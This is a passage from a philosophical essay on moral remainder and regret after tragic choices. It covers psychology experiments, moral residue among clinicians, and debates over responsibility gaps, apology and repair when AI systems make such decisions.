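People tend to think better of someone who takes a long time over a choice between two sacred values. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* by asking 228 people to judge an imaginary hospital director called Robert. In the tragic version of the story, Robert has one liver for two desperately ill boys, five-year-old Johnny and a six-year-old. In the taboo version, he can spend $1,000,000 on a transplant that will save Johnny, or on better equipment and on salaries that would attract talented doctors. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and needed much time and thought. The researchers also varied what he chose.

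Participants rated the decision on 7-point scales, including how bad, foolish, immoral and unfair it was and how much it disgusted them. The researchers combined these ratings into a measure of moral outrage:

| Robert's choice | Slow and difficult | Quick and easy |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo version, keeps the money for the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Taboo version, saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Tragic version, saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
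| Tragic version, saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

People disapproved of Robert's hesitation when he was choosing between Johnny and money, even if he ended up saving Johnny. They disapproved if he did not hesitate when the choice was between two children, whichever boy he saved. Their wish to see him fired or punished followed much the same pattern. Tetlock and colleagues think that taking a long time to compare a child with a sum of money shows that Robert thinks the child might have a price, whereas taking a long time to choose between two children shows respect for both.

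Whenever Robert decided quickly in these stories, he also found the decision easy, so we can't tell whether people minded the speed or the ease. A quick decision can still be agonising, as it may have been for the official at the floodgate, who had to act before the levee broke.

The results also complicate Tessman's appeal to Tetlock. She thinks reasoning about whether to give up a child can itself be a betrayal. Participants reacted that way when Robert weighed a child against money, but not when he weighed one child against another. Robert isn't the boys' father, though, and people might judge a parent differently.

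### Moral cleansing

Tetlock and colleagues also measured *moral cleansing*, their term for acting to reaffirm a value after a threat to it. They asked participants in the hospital experiment how willing they were to volunteer for a city campaign to increase organ donation. Average willingness was 4.88 out of 7 after the taboo version and 4.06 after the tragic one. It was highest, at 5.33, when Robert had thought for a long time about the money, and it was almost as high when he then saved Johnny as when he didn't. It was lowest, at 3.87, when he had thought for a long time about the two boys.

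This is a little surprising, because the campaign addresses the shortage of donors, which is the only reason one boy will die in the tragic version. Ruth Marcus thought that recognising a remainder motivates people to prevent the next conflict, but here the people who had read about a tragic conflict were *less* willing to help prevent another. Perhaps this is because they had only read about it, and a director who had actually turned a child away might well want to join the campaign.

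In another experiment, the researchers asked 127 student political activists whether they would help to defeat an invented ballot measure that would legalise buying and selling adoption rights. Half answered before judging a list of taboo trade-offs, such as selling votes or body parts, and half answered afterwards. Judging the list first raised willingness from 4.35 to 5.68 among liberals and from 4.48 to 5.46 among conservatives. It made almost no difference to libertarians, who didn't mind the measure, or to Marxists, who were strongly against it either way.

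Only one of these experiments comes close to asking people about something they had done themselves. Its 330 participants played insurance agents and set a price for a homeowner in a neighbourhood with a high risk of fire. Some then learned that the people in the high-risk neighbourhoods, who would pay the most, were mostly Black. Participants with liberal views on race cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. The liberals also became more interested in attending African American cultural events and a rally for racial equality, and slightly more interested in helping to look for a missing student.

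The researchers expected this interest to be strongest among liberals who hadn't yet had a chance to correct their price, but the order made no difference. Cleansing therefore seems separate from repair. A lower premium helps the homeowner, but the agent's attendance at a rally does not. If the official gave money to a museum of burial customs, she might feel she was on the right side again, but she would still owe the community whatever she owed before.

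All these measures record what people said they would do. Evidence for other kinds of cleansing is shaky. In a 2006 experiment, Zhong and Liljenquist found that people who had recalled a misdeed were more likely to choose antiseptic wipes over other products, but several attempts to replicate this have failed.

### How such choices feel to the person choosing

Tetlock's participants mostly judged somebody else, whereas Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) asked people to take the decision-maker's position. In their first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich each read three scenarios. In one, a taboo trade-off, the student is president of a village that has suffered a severe flood and can pay for either better flood protection or a facelift of the village square. In the tragic version, the alternative to flood protection is training for unemployed teenagers. The third kind, a *routine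 trade-off*, sets two ordinary values against each other, in this case a higher salary against more holiday.

On 7-point scales, the students rated the taboo choices easiest (2.34), the routine choice slightly harder (2.89) and the tragic choices much harder (5.25). Negative feelings were weakest for the routine choice (2.90), somewhat stronger for the taboo choices (3.28) and strongest for the tragic ones (4.75). A second experiment, with 130 students and better measures, gave the same order for difficulty. Tragic choices again felt worst, but the difference in feeling between taboo and routine choices was too small to be reliable.

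The students in the first experiment found taboo choices easier than routine ones but also more unpleasant, so bad feeling doesn't just reflect uncertainty about what to do. This fits the case of the official, who had no doubt about opening the gate. But the students reported their feelings *before* they recorded a choice, so the experiments measured how it feels to face a conflict, not the moral remainder left after it is over. The feelings were also fairly mild, which is unsurprising because the students were only imagining that they ran a village.

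*(How) Do you regret killing one to save five?* (Goldstein-Greenwood, Conway and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *affective regret* (feeling bad about a decision) from *cognitive regret* (thinking about how it might have gone differently). Participants made, or imagined making, decisions about whether to kill one person to save several. Those who chose to kill reliably reported more affective regret than those who refused, and sometimes less cognitive regret. In general, they felt worse about the decision but were less inclined to change it.

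These results suggest that ordinary people can feel agent-regret as Williams described it, without wishing they had acted otherwise. People who were surer of their decision felt worse about it. This finding counts against McConnell's suggestion that people's questions about whether they did the right thing are evidence against dilemmas, at least if he meant that such questions explain most of the pain.

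The results fit less well with Hurka's proportionality view. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five loses five lives, and someone who agrees loses one. If people felt regret in proportion to the loss, those who refused would have felt worse. People's feelings seem to depend a good deal on what they themselves did, as Williams would expect. Hare would expect this too, since people who have learned not to kill will find it painful to do so. Hurka could reply that his view is about how people should feel, not how they do feel.

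Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues interpret their findings using a *dual-process* theory of moral judgement, in which quick emotional reactions lead people to refuse to cause harm and slower reasoning leads them to accept it for a better outcome. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises that theory, but even if the theory is wrong, people could still feel distress about a decision without wanting to change it.

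### Consistent compromises

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people weigh moral values on a common measure. Most experiments on moral dilemmas offer only two options, but this one allowed compromises. In its scenario, country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only B's army, 6 million soldiers will die and almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities, B will surrender at once, and 4 million civilians will die but almost no soldiers. A can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants said which solution felt morally right.

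The researchers gave 1,745 American adults 21 scenarios of this kind, with different numbers of deaths, and then the same 21 again with one fact changed. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers had been drafted. In the changed version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. 71% of participants chose a compromise in at least one of the two versions they saw, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers.

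People who compromise might be choosing at random, so the researchers tested whether each person's answers were consistent. They used the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, a standard from economics. A person violates it if some of their choices imply that outcome *a* is better than outcome *b*, while others imply that *b* is at least as good as *a*. Violations are easy to make by accident across 21 overlapping scenarios, and simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61. In the basic version, 71% of the real participants had none, and even among those who compromised, 59% had none.

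Answers as consistent as this fit a single function that ranks every solution. If *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, the function that fitted the average answers was close to

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where α is the weight given to civilians. It was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The square roots make compromise attractive, because sparing the first million people on either side adds more to v than sparing the last million. In the example above, a weight of 0.61 favours sparing about 2 million civilians and saving about 2.9 million soldiers. A weight of 0.80 favours sparing about 2.9 million civilians and saving only 1.6 million soldiers.

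Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, but add that people's choices may not match what they say. Guzmán's participants didn't give civilian lives infinite weight. We should expect this if people refuse to trade lives for money but will trade them for other lives.

Guzmán and colleagues see these results as evidence against Joshua Greene's version of the dual-process theory, in which the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against anything else. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory would also have to explain why the compromises are so consistent, and that no version of it does. They seem to be right. Greene's theory would have easily explained a remainder, though, because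 an alarm that reasoning can't switch off might continue after the choice.

Even if people do weigh lives on one scale, the best solution can leave a moral remainder. In the example, it still kills about 2 million civilians and leaves about 3 million soldiers to die. The function ranks this outcome above the others, but that doesn't imply that the soldiers' survival makes up for the civilians' deaths. Both groups still have positive weight in the function after the choice, and the score doesn't record who died.

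Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds the function for a particular problem and that the function then fades from memory or is erased, which seems hard to reconcile with a moral remainder. Their evidence is that people who changed their answers when the facts changed were still consistent within each version, which suggests that they had built a new function. But this doesn't show that they forgot the civilians, just as a woman can forget how she weighed two job offers and still remember the colleagues she left behind. The experiment leaves open whether people who weigh consistently also feel regret, because the researchers didn't ask participants how they felt afterwards.

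It may also have hidden some conflict. Flanigan and Si point out that forcing people to pick an option conceals any inability to decide and may lead them to answer arbitrarily. The answers were consistent, so probably few were arbitrary, but someone who felt torn every time could still have answered consistently. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) raises a different doubt, that real decisions rarely come with a clear table of deaths on each side. The official knew roughly what would happen to the town and the graves, but she had no given rate for weighing graves against lives.

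### Moral residue in hospitals

Nurses and doctors face such choices in real life, and researchers have studied their "moral residue" for decades, though the term has a different history in medicine. *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* quotes a definition in which *moral distress* arises when "one knows the right thing to do, but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible". For example, a nurse may be sure that a dying patient should have no more aggressive treatment, but have to keep giving it because the doctors or the family insist. According to *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026), Webster and Baylis used "moral residue" for what people carry with them after they compromise themselves or others compromise them.

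Epstein and Hamric's *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* describes how a nurse's moral distress rises during each troubling case and falls afterwards, but not quite to its earlier level. The moral residue that remains becomes the baseline for the next case. According to the summary of the model in *Adverse Moral Selection*, this tends to end in numbness, increasingly frequent conscientious refusals, or burnout and resignation. Epstein and Hamric doubted that hospitals could eliminate moral distress, and wanted them to recognise that the cases which cause it keep recurring.

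This residue isn't the moral remainder that philosophers discuss. The nurse believes she took part in something wrong because somebody stopped her from doing what was right, whereas the official did what was right without being stopped. If the nurse feels guilty, her guilt doesn't raise the puzzle of how someone can have reason for regret after choosing well. Many nursing papers still use the narrow sense. *Predictors of Moral Distress Among Nurses* (2026), for example, describes residue as building up when nurses repeatedly can't act on their own judgement. Other researchers have widened the definition of moral distress to any distress that a morally challenging event directly causes. That would cover both the nurse and the official, so a high score under the wider definition could come from either of them.

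The evidence that residue builds up is mixed. *Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams* (2026) found a correlation of 0.52 between distress and the intention to leave among Serbian staff. It describes this as consistent with the crescendo effect, but a survey taken at one time can't show that baseline distress is rising. In the Netherlands, *Moral distress and ethical climate in intensive care medicine during COVID-19* found less moral distress among 345 intensive care nurses and 40 intensive care doctors during the pandemic than in a group from a year before it. *Physicians' Distress Related to Moral Issues and Mental Health* found that doctors' moral distress fell over the three months after a wave of infections, while moral injury, a more lasting kind of harm, persisted.

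These findings don't refute Epstein and Hamric. If the most distressed staff resign or go numb, as the model predicts, the average among those who remain may fall. Settling the matter would require a study that followed the same people for years, including those who left.

### The last bed

Triage is much closer to the official's case. *Moral Distress of Intensive Care Nurses* reports that Italian intensive care staff sometimes had to choose whom to treat during the pandemic. *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a study of Italian emergency and critical care doctors, lists having too few resources for all incoming patients among the most common causes of their distress. A doctor who gives the last bed to the patient most likely to survive has followed the rules and done nothing wrong, but another patient who needed the bed still goes without it.

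Tuvida (2026) argues in *Beyond Moral Regret* that this doctor still has an obligation to the patient in the corridor but can't meet it. Some philosophers object that the "last bed dilemma" is a fallacy, because no two patients are ever equally ill and triage rules give an objective way to rank them. Tuvida answers that the rules only move the tragic choice to the doctors who apply them, whose preferences and biases then affect it. That may be so, but even if the rules worked perfectly, one patient would still go without a bed, so the objection doesn't address the moral remainder.

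Tuvida describes clinicians who feel agent-regret after blameless decisions, including correct triage decisions, and distinguishes this from guilt. He thinks they often cope badly with it. Some deny that the choice was tragic, some leave the decision to a committee or a scoring system, and some take responsibility for everything, including deaths they couldn't have prevented. He also cites research in which longer deliberation tends to intensify regret. If he and Tetlock are both right, the long, careful thought that makes other people respect a doctor's tragic choice may also make it harder for the doctor to live with.

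Tuvida's own proposal comes from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that our responsibility for other people is unlimited and begins before we reason about it. On this view, the doctor's regret is a sign of loyalty to the patient she couldn't save, and she doesn't have to prove that her decision was the best one. This is humane, but unlimited responsibility looks rather like the burden Tuvida warns against, and a doctor who already blames herself for every death may not find this view a relief.

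### Whether a common feeling is a fitting one

None of these findings can show that people who feel guilty about a choice have done wrong. Even if every doctor in Italy had felt guilty about the patients in the corridor, they could all have been mistaken in thinking they had done wrong.

Tetlock's study of activists shows why it is a bad idea to infer that a feeling is fitting from how common it is. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists were outraged by the sale of votes and body parts, but libertarians hardly minded. If outrage were fitting whenever most people felt it, then whether it was fitting would depend on how many people were libertarians. Tessman could accept that what is fitting depends in some way on what a whole community feels, but even she doesn't trust every intuition that a community shares.

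The strength of a feeling is no better evidence. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Regret*, found that people regretted both their actions and their failures to act more strongly when the researchers highlighted some of the available options. Highlighting a larger set of options weakened the regret. Showing the official a single photograph of the burial ground could probably make her feel worse than showing her a map of the whole valley, though her reason for regret would be the same.

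Experiments can still test factual claims that philosophers make in passing. Work on affective regret, for example, tests whether people can feel bad about a decision they wouldn't change. Experiments could also show whether people's feelings change with the facts that would make those feelings fitting. Guzmán's participants accepted more civilian deaths when the civilians had supported the war and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered, and 69% of them never departed from this pattern. A similar experiment on regret could vary whether the community had released the official from her promise before she opened the gate. If people in her position felt the same either way, we would have reason to doubt that their regret was about the promise. If they felt less regret when the community had released them, they would at least be responding to a fact that bears on whether regret is fitting.

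Whether people feel bad after such a choice proves little about whether they still owe something to those it harmed. In Epstein and Hamric's model, some clinicians go numb after enough distressing cases. A doctor who has turned away so many patients that she feels nothing about the latest one may still owe his family an explanation.

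## Whether a machine should carry a remainder

A debt that doesn't depend on the doctor's feelings might also arise when no person made the decision. Suppose a company has built an AI system to control the official's floodgate. The river authority runs the system, and the official switched it on. The official's promise to the community still stands. One night the river rises, the system opens the gate within seconds, and the water destroys the burial ground. The decision was right, and as far as anyone can tell, the machine feels nothing.

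The machine's designers could have built in any of the three parts of the remainder. A record of the lost value is the easiest to defend. A log that lists the graves among the losses, along with the promise and the people it was made to, takes little work and requires no theory of machine minds. Without the log, it may be impossible to tell the community why the gate opened.

To track the unmet claim, the system would also have to keep the promise on a list of unfinished business and alert the authority until somebody had dealt with it. It could do this even if the community's claim is against somebody else, much as a shop's ledger records debts that aren't its own.

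The hard part of the question is whether a machine can feel regret. It could express regret without feeling any, and it is unclear what would show that it felt some. One philosopher considers it a merit that machines can choose between conflicting sacred values without feeling anything.

### Danaher on welcome gaps

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, its designers can no longer control or predict what it does, so there may be nobody to hold responsible for the harm it causes. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, and most of them want to close it. John Danaher once took the usual view. Gogoshin (2024) cites a 2016 paper of his for the worry that such gaps undermine public trust in the rule of law. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should welcome some of them:

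1. Many moral choices are tragic. Obligations or values conflict, no decision can reconcile them, and any choice leaves a moral "taint".
2. People cope with the taint by denying that the choice was tragic, by delegating it, or by making it themselves and bearing the consequences. Each of these has costs.
3. A large part of the cost of delegating is that somebody else has to carry the burden instead.
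4. Machines can make the choice without suffering.
5. Delegating to a machine is therefore cheaper, but only if we don't trace responsibility back to a person afterwards.
6. So we have reason to welcome some responsibility gaps.

For step 1, Danaher relies on Williams and Tessman, but he counts far more choices as tragic than the stories of Agamemnon and Sophie would suggest. For example, giving money to a deworming charity means not giving it to a local charity for the homeless, whose suffering continues. He thinks such conflicts are everywhere because there are many values and each person is unique, so a duty to one person can't substitute for a duty to another. Danaher says that if someone doubts both claims, it may be enough that choices *seem* tragic to people, or that people are unsure.

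That fallback makes the argument easier to accept but changes its subject. If a choice only has to seem tragic, then the burden a machine removes is the distress of the person choosing, but the community below the dam has lost its graves regardless of how the official feels.

The drawbacks in step 2 are real. Denial spares people distress and keeps them from brooding until they can't act, but it rewards ignorance and may fail when people are repeatedly reminded of the facts. People who bear such choices themselves can suffer badly, and others may blame them unfairly for decisions that had no good outcome. Delegation can concentrate the burden on a few people. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatising material so that users don't have to. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions, and Danaher grants that using machines doesn't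 solve this problem. He limits his argument to tragic choices and to reliable machines that don't feel distress.

One of the four criticisms Danaher answers is that drawing lots would be just as painless. If a life raft will sink unless one of three sailors goes overboard, a lottery seems fair, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth most. Danaher agrees, but thinks lotteries suit only evenly balanced cases. When a health service divides its budget among hospitals, it needs a method that weighs the considerations. This is a good answer, since a lottery at the floodgate could have drowned the town.

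Another criticism is that delegating is itself a choice. Ezio Di Nucci holds that people don't lose any responsibility for an outcome by delegating. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for how they divided the budget, they remain responsible when they give the job to a machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a commander bears responsibility when his autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, because he could have left it switched off.

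Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless whatever the outcome. Two farmers who take a dispute over a shared field to an arbitrator do so to separate themselves from the decision. He adds that we should be slow to blame people for delegating a tragic choice, and that perhaps nobody should have been held responsible for it even without the machine. But the comparison with the farmers depends on both having agreed to accept the verdict, and the community never agreed to let a machine decide about its graves. A blameless choice can also leave something owed, as it did for the backpacker who broke into the cabin and still had to pay for the furniture.

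A third worry is *agency laundering*, in which people hide their part in an outcome behind a machine. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham accused Facebook of this because it blamed a complex algorithm for antisemitic advertising categories, although it profited from the advertising. Danaher answers that in a truly tragic choice nothing of equal value gets laundered, and that people should openly debate whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. If unexpected harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. But the organisation that wants to avoid blame will often be the one that describes the choice as tragic, so the debate would need to include people the choice could harm.

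The last criticism is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Courts in several American states used a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that no scoring system can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. A programmer has to write down the compromise that a judge can leave vague. Danaher accepts that designers can build systems that expose these trade-offs. He points out that they can also build opaque ones, which he thinks are sometimes better because they spare people the burden.

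He concedes that this leads to a "meta-tragedy". If designers choose delegation, the reasons for having a person bear the choice still hold, so the design decision leaves its own taint.

Danaher's proposal seems weakest on opacity, because the community needs the same record that would distress the official. His case is stronger if we separate the kinds of responsibility gap. He reports a classification from a European Commission study of driverless vehicles, in which there may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to explain it publicly and nobody to pay for it. Looking ahead, there may also be nobody with a duty to prevent the harm and nobody who tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility. We could welcome the gap in blame after a justified choice and still close the others. Danaher also wants to relieve people of some responsibility for future choices, but if that included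 the duty to prevent harm, nobody would have to build the second flood channel.

### Adam and the app

Robert Sparrow thinks moral choices can't be delegated in the way Danaher hopes. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who taught that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often favoured his own family, and he left no instructions. Adam consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He does what it recommends and sleeps well that night.

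Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. If the advice is wrong, they can console themselves that they relied on a good source. Adam can't, because any remorse he feels later will be about *his* decision, however good his app was.

The explanation comes from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, because the answer is the same whoever does it, but a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Adam may ask for advice from a friend who has faced the same decision, and she may help him see what is at stake, but her advice carries weight partly because of the life she has led. An app has not led a life, so Sparrow thinks it can help only in the way a book can.

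The example combines two complaints. The easier one to answer is that Adam is shallow because he stops thinking once he has the answer. That complaint would disappear if the app had given him reasons and he had spent a week testing them. But the decision would still be his, and that is what matters for the remainder. This also suggests a limit to Danaher's comparison with arbitration, because the farmers only want a fair division, whereas Adam has a duty to his father that he can't hand to anyone else. The official is more like Adam, because she gave her word.

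Sparrow also denies that a machine could take over the remorse. He argues that we could believe in its remorse only if we could tell real remorse from a false show of it. We judge this in people by their faces, their bodies and the lives they lead among us, but no amount of output from a machine could settle whether it felt what it displayed. He struggles to imagine guilt ever blighting a machine's life or forgiveness transforming it.

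A functionalist, who thinks a mental state is whatever plays the right role in behaviour, will say this demands too much. *Moral zombies* considers the objection that a system which responds to moral reasons, limits harm and changes when people criticise it is a moral agent, whatever goes on inside. Its first answer is that nobody may ever build a full equivalent, which is weak because it would fail if somebody did. Sparrow's reliance on faces is also questionable, because people accept remorse in letters from strangers they will never meet. His better reply is that we already know what remorse is in a human life, so we know what the writer of an insincere letter would be hiding.

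### Who bears the weight of a correct decision

Sparrow starts with the person who chooses, while Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, starts with the person who has to live with the choice. She asks what a defendant or a patient loses when an AI system makes a decision that human experts agree was correct. There is no error for anyone to answer for, so what they lose isn't accountability in the usual sense.

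Susienka's answer is *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply because they are persons. She thinks a man sentenced to life in prison deserves to be sentenced by someone who understands what this means for his particular life and endorses the decision as her own. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". A court that reads out a program's output has treated him as one of a class of similar people. She also thinks that judges and doctors who keep handing these decisions to programs will lose the ability to make them.

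Susienka doubts that having a human sign off each decision would be enough, because people under pressure to be efficient seldom override a machine, and the person who signs may end up mainly as somebody to blame. A human decision-maker may also fail to give anybody recognition, as might happen with a judge who has fifty cases to hear before lunch or one of the numb clinicians Epstein and Hamric describe. But we can criticise such a judge for failing to do what a judge should, and that criticism would make no sense against a program.

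Susienka concedes that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone whose country has a history of biased courts may prefer one. She also sets aside urgent decisions like those of driverless cars and weapons, which would exclude the night of the flood but not the weeks after it. In those weeks, someone at the authority could study what the system did, decide whether she would have done the same and, if so, tell the community in person that she stands by it. That is less than Susienka asks for, because the graves are already gone, but it is much more than sending a copy of the log.

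In a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Linda Eggert gives a related reason for caution about letting machines decide whom to harm. She thinks a moral agent needs *moral receptiveness*, which includes the ability to notice and reason about the moral features of a situation, a desire to get the decision right, and scruples about getting it wrong. She also thinks some decisions *should* be difficult. A machine might follow a rulebook so well that it behaves exactly as if it had duties, but she finds such a machine unsatisfying because it can't care whether it does the right thing. She argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do what is right.

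Eggert also raises a puzzle about unmet claims. If only a being with duties can violate a right, and machines have no duties, then someone harmed by a machine may seem merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. She finds this hard to accept, because victims normally have rights that don't vanish when a machine does the harm. The puzzle is easier to solve in the floodgate case, because the official promised that the ground would stay dry, whoever or whatever controlled the gate.

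A machine might, however, do less harm. Eggert agrees that there is value in a world where wrongdoers can make amends to their victims, but she thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that someone can make amends for it. If the system at the floodgate will save towns that a tired official would lose, its lack of scruples is a poor reason to remove it, and a better reason to make sure that someone with scruples deals with the consequences.

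Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, go further and argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person in the same situation. Their first reason is that others can know in advance how the machine will behave and adapt to it. Their second is that its programmers may not know who will gain or lose, which can justify a rule that would be hard to justify to identified victims. Only the first reason applies to the floodgate. If the authority publishes the river level at which the gate will open, the community has years to move its dead or demand a second channel. But the programmers know who will lose, since the burial ground is on every map of the valley.

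### User, operator or developer

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) sets out an older argument of Sparrow's that seems to leave nobody to carry the remainder. Neither the developers nor the user can control everything an autonomous system does, and it makes no sense to hold the system responsible. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, adds that designers are a long way from the eventual harm and that large teams dilute each member's part in it.

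These are good reasons not to blame any one of them for the whole outcome, but weaker reasons to think that nobody has to explain or pay. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He builds on Williams's example of the lorry driver, who wasn't at fault but still had to answer to the child's parents in a way that bystanders didn't. If being answerable doesn't require fault, then the official, the authority and the company may all be answerable for the graves.

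Abundance has its own danger, since each of them can wait for the others. It helps to ask which part of the remainder each is in a position to deal with:

| What remains | Who is best placed to deal with it |
|---|---|
| Explaining how the system weighed the graves | The developer, through the operator |
| Paying for a place of remembrance | The operator, with the town that benefited |
| Apologising for the broken promise | The official who made it |
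| Preventing a repetition | The operator and the developer |

If the official had already retired, the authority in whose name she gave her word could apologise, though the apology would be weaker. A system with no identifiable owner is a harder case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep operating after its owner dies, or its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. It suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself, or some entity associated with it, accountable. A fund attached to the system could pay for the damage but couldn't explain or apologise.

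Wong and Rieder (2025), in *After Harm*, discuss what organisations should do after an algorithm has hurt people. They complain that AI policy concentrates on prevention and barely covers the aftermath. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, find the same imbalance in research, where far more people have worked on identifying and auditing harms than on what follows them.

Wong and Rieder's main example is the British school grades of 2020, which an algorithm had adjusted. The exam boards withdrew the adjusted grades after protests. The algorithm had also lowered grades in Bangladesh, where researchers found that students still felt a deep sense of injustice after their grades improved. Many had blamed their teachers, who had no say in the algorithm. The students later apologised, but the teachers still resented the boards for using them as "human shields".

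Switching off a system, reversing its decisions and paying compensation are therefore not always enough. Wong and Rieder draw on the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who listed six tasks of moral repair:

- placing responsibility on those who share it;
- acknowledging the wrong and the harm;
- reaffirming the standards that the wrong called into doubt;
- rebuilding trust in those standards and in people's willingness to keep them;
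- nourishing hope that this trust is deserved;
- reconnecting those who did the wrong with those who suffered it, as far as possible.

When an algorithm harms someone, those responsible may include its developers, the organisation that used it and whoever authorised its use. Where no individual can be identified, Wong and Rieder propose that the wider community should take on the repair, so that victims don't suffer a second injury.

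The grading case and Walker's list both concern wrongdoing, so some of the repair doesn't fit a decision that was right. Wong and Rieder recommend assurances that the harm won't happen again. The exam boards could honestly give one, because they could stop using the algorithm. The authority can't, because it would want the gate to open again if the same flood came tomorrow with the same single channel. It can only promise to make the harm less likely. It also shouldn't repent of saving the town. But it can acknowledge the loss, accept that the promise was binding and let the community question the people who set the system's priorities.

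Communal responsibility also requires care about who belongs to the community. If everyone in the valley shares the cost of repair equally, the people who lost their graves will help pay for their own compensation, so the burden should fall on the town first. Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* describes a task that everyone can share, to keep examining whether the uses of AI and the norms that govern them are just. In the valley, that would include asking whether a machine should be weighing graves at all.

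### Reasons to leave the residue out

Some people will object that a machine's regret would be insincere. If the gate system sent the community a message saying it was deeply sorry, the authority might feel that the matter was closed, even though no person had apologized. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, found that research with users had hardly examined admissions of moral fault by machines, so designers would have little evidence to guide them.

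A defender can answer that the system needn't claim any feeling. It could truthfully report that it opened the gate at ten past two, that doing so overrode a promise, and that a named person at the authority will visit the community. This answer keeps the record and the claim but gives up the feeling. A defender who wants the feeling too faces a dilemma. Expressing regret that the system doesn't have deceives people. But if the regret is real, designers have made something that suffers so that people don't have to, and Danaher's main reason for delegating to machines disappears. The defender might reply that regret can be mild and still be fitting, as it often is in people. That is possible, but nobody needs to risk creating regret in a machine if people can carry out the repair themselves.

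A more practical objection is that carrying a remainder could make a machine hesitate. Danaher warns that people who dwell on their moral regrets may second-guess themselves and avoid hard decisions, and that this could be worse than denying the conflict. A gate system that had flooded one burial ground might wait too long before flooding another. Designers might even be tempted to add a delay because people think better of those who agonise over tragic choices, but a delay at the floodgate would put the town at risk.

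The best reply is to do the two jobs at different times. On the night, the system chooses by the priorities people have already set, and writes its record afterwards. In the dry season, the authority reads the record and looks for a way to avoid the next conflict. A remainder can be useful even if it doesn't affect the choice. The official's regret wouldn't have changed her choice on the night either, but it could still have led her to build the second channel.

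The prospect of atonement could also make harm easier. An authority with a compensation fund and an automated standard apology may come to treat flooded graves as an ordinary expense. Eggert considers a version of this worry, that compensating later could serve as permission to harm now, and compares it to selling indulgences. She answers that we can value the ability to make amends without thinking that it makes the harm more permissible.

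That is right in principle, and designers can implement it by leaving the planned amends out of the calculation that decides whether to open the gate. This won't stop the authority from growing careless when it sets the priorities. The record is more useful for preventing that than any display of regret. If the gate has overridden the same promise in three of the last five years, the community can point to the entries and ask why nobody has dug the channel.

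## Systems built to register guilt, apologise or repair

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam described an "ethical adaptor" for military robots, in which a variable representing guilt restricted what the robot could do. This is a reasonable response to a mistake, because a robot that has wrongly caused harm is safer with fewer options. It works badly after a justified choice. If the system at the floodgate had a guilt variable that rose when the burial ground flooded, and it then lost the power to open the gate, the town would drown in the next flood. Restricting the system also does nothing for people who have already lost something.

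An agent that Harland and colleagues built in 2023 has a similar weakness. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) summarises its method as "Act-Assess-Apologise", in which the agent identifies behaviour that a user didn't want, apologises, and adapts its later actions to the user's preferences. The agent pursues several weighted objectives and changes the weights when the user is displeased. A cleaning robot that worked this way might learn to give less weight to speed and more to staying out of people's way.

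The community below the dam would certainly be displeased that its graves were flooded. If the system responded by giving the burial ground enough extra weight, it would keep the gate shut next time and let the town flood. But the community may have wanted an explanation and some amends, without wanting the town to be flooded instead. An agent that can only respond to a complaint by changing its priorities can't distinguish a complaint that it chose wrongly from a complaint that it owes the community something.

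### An agent that picks its reason at random

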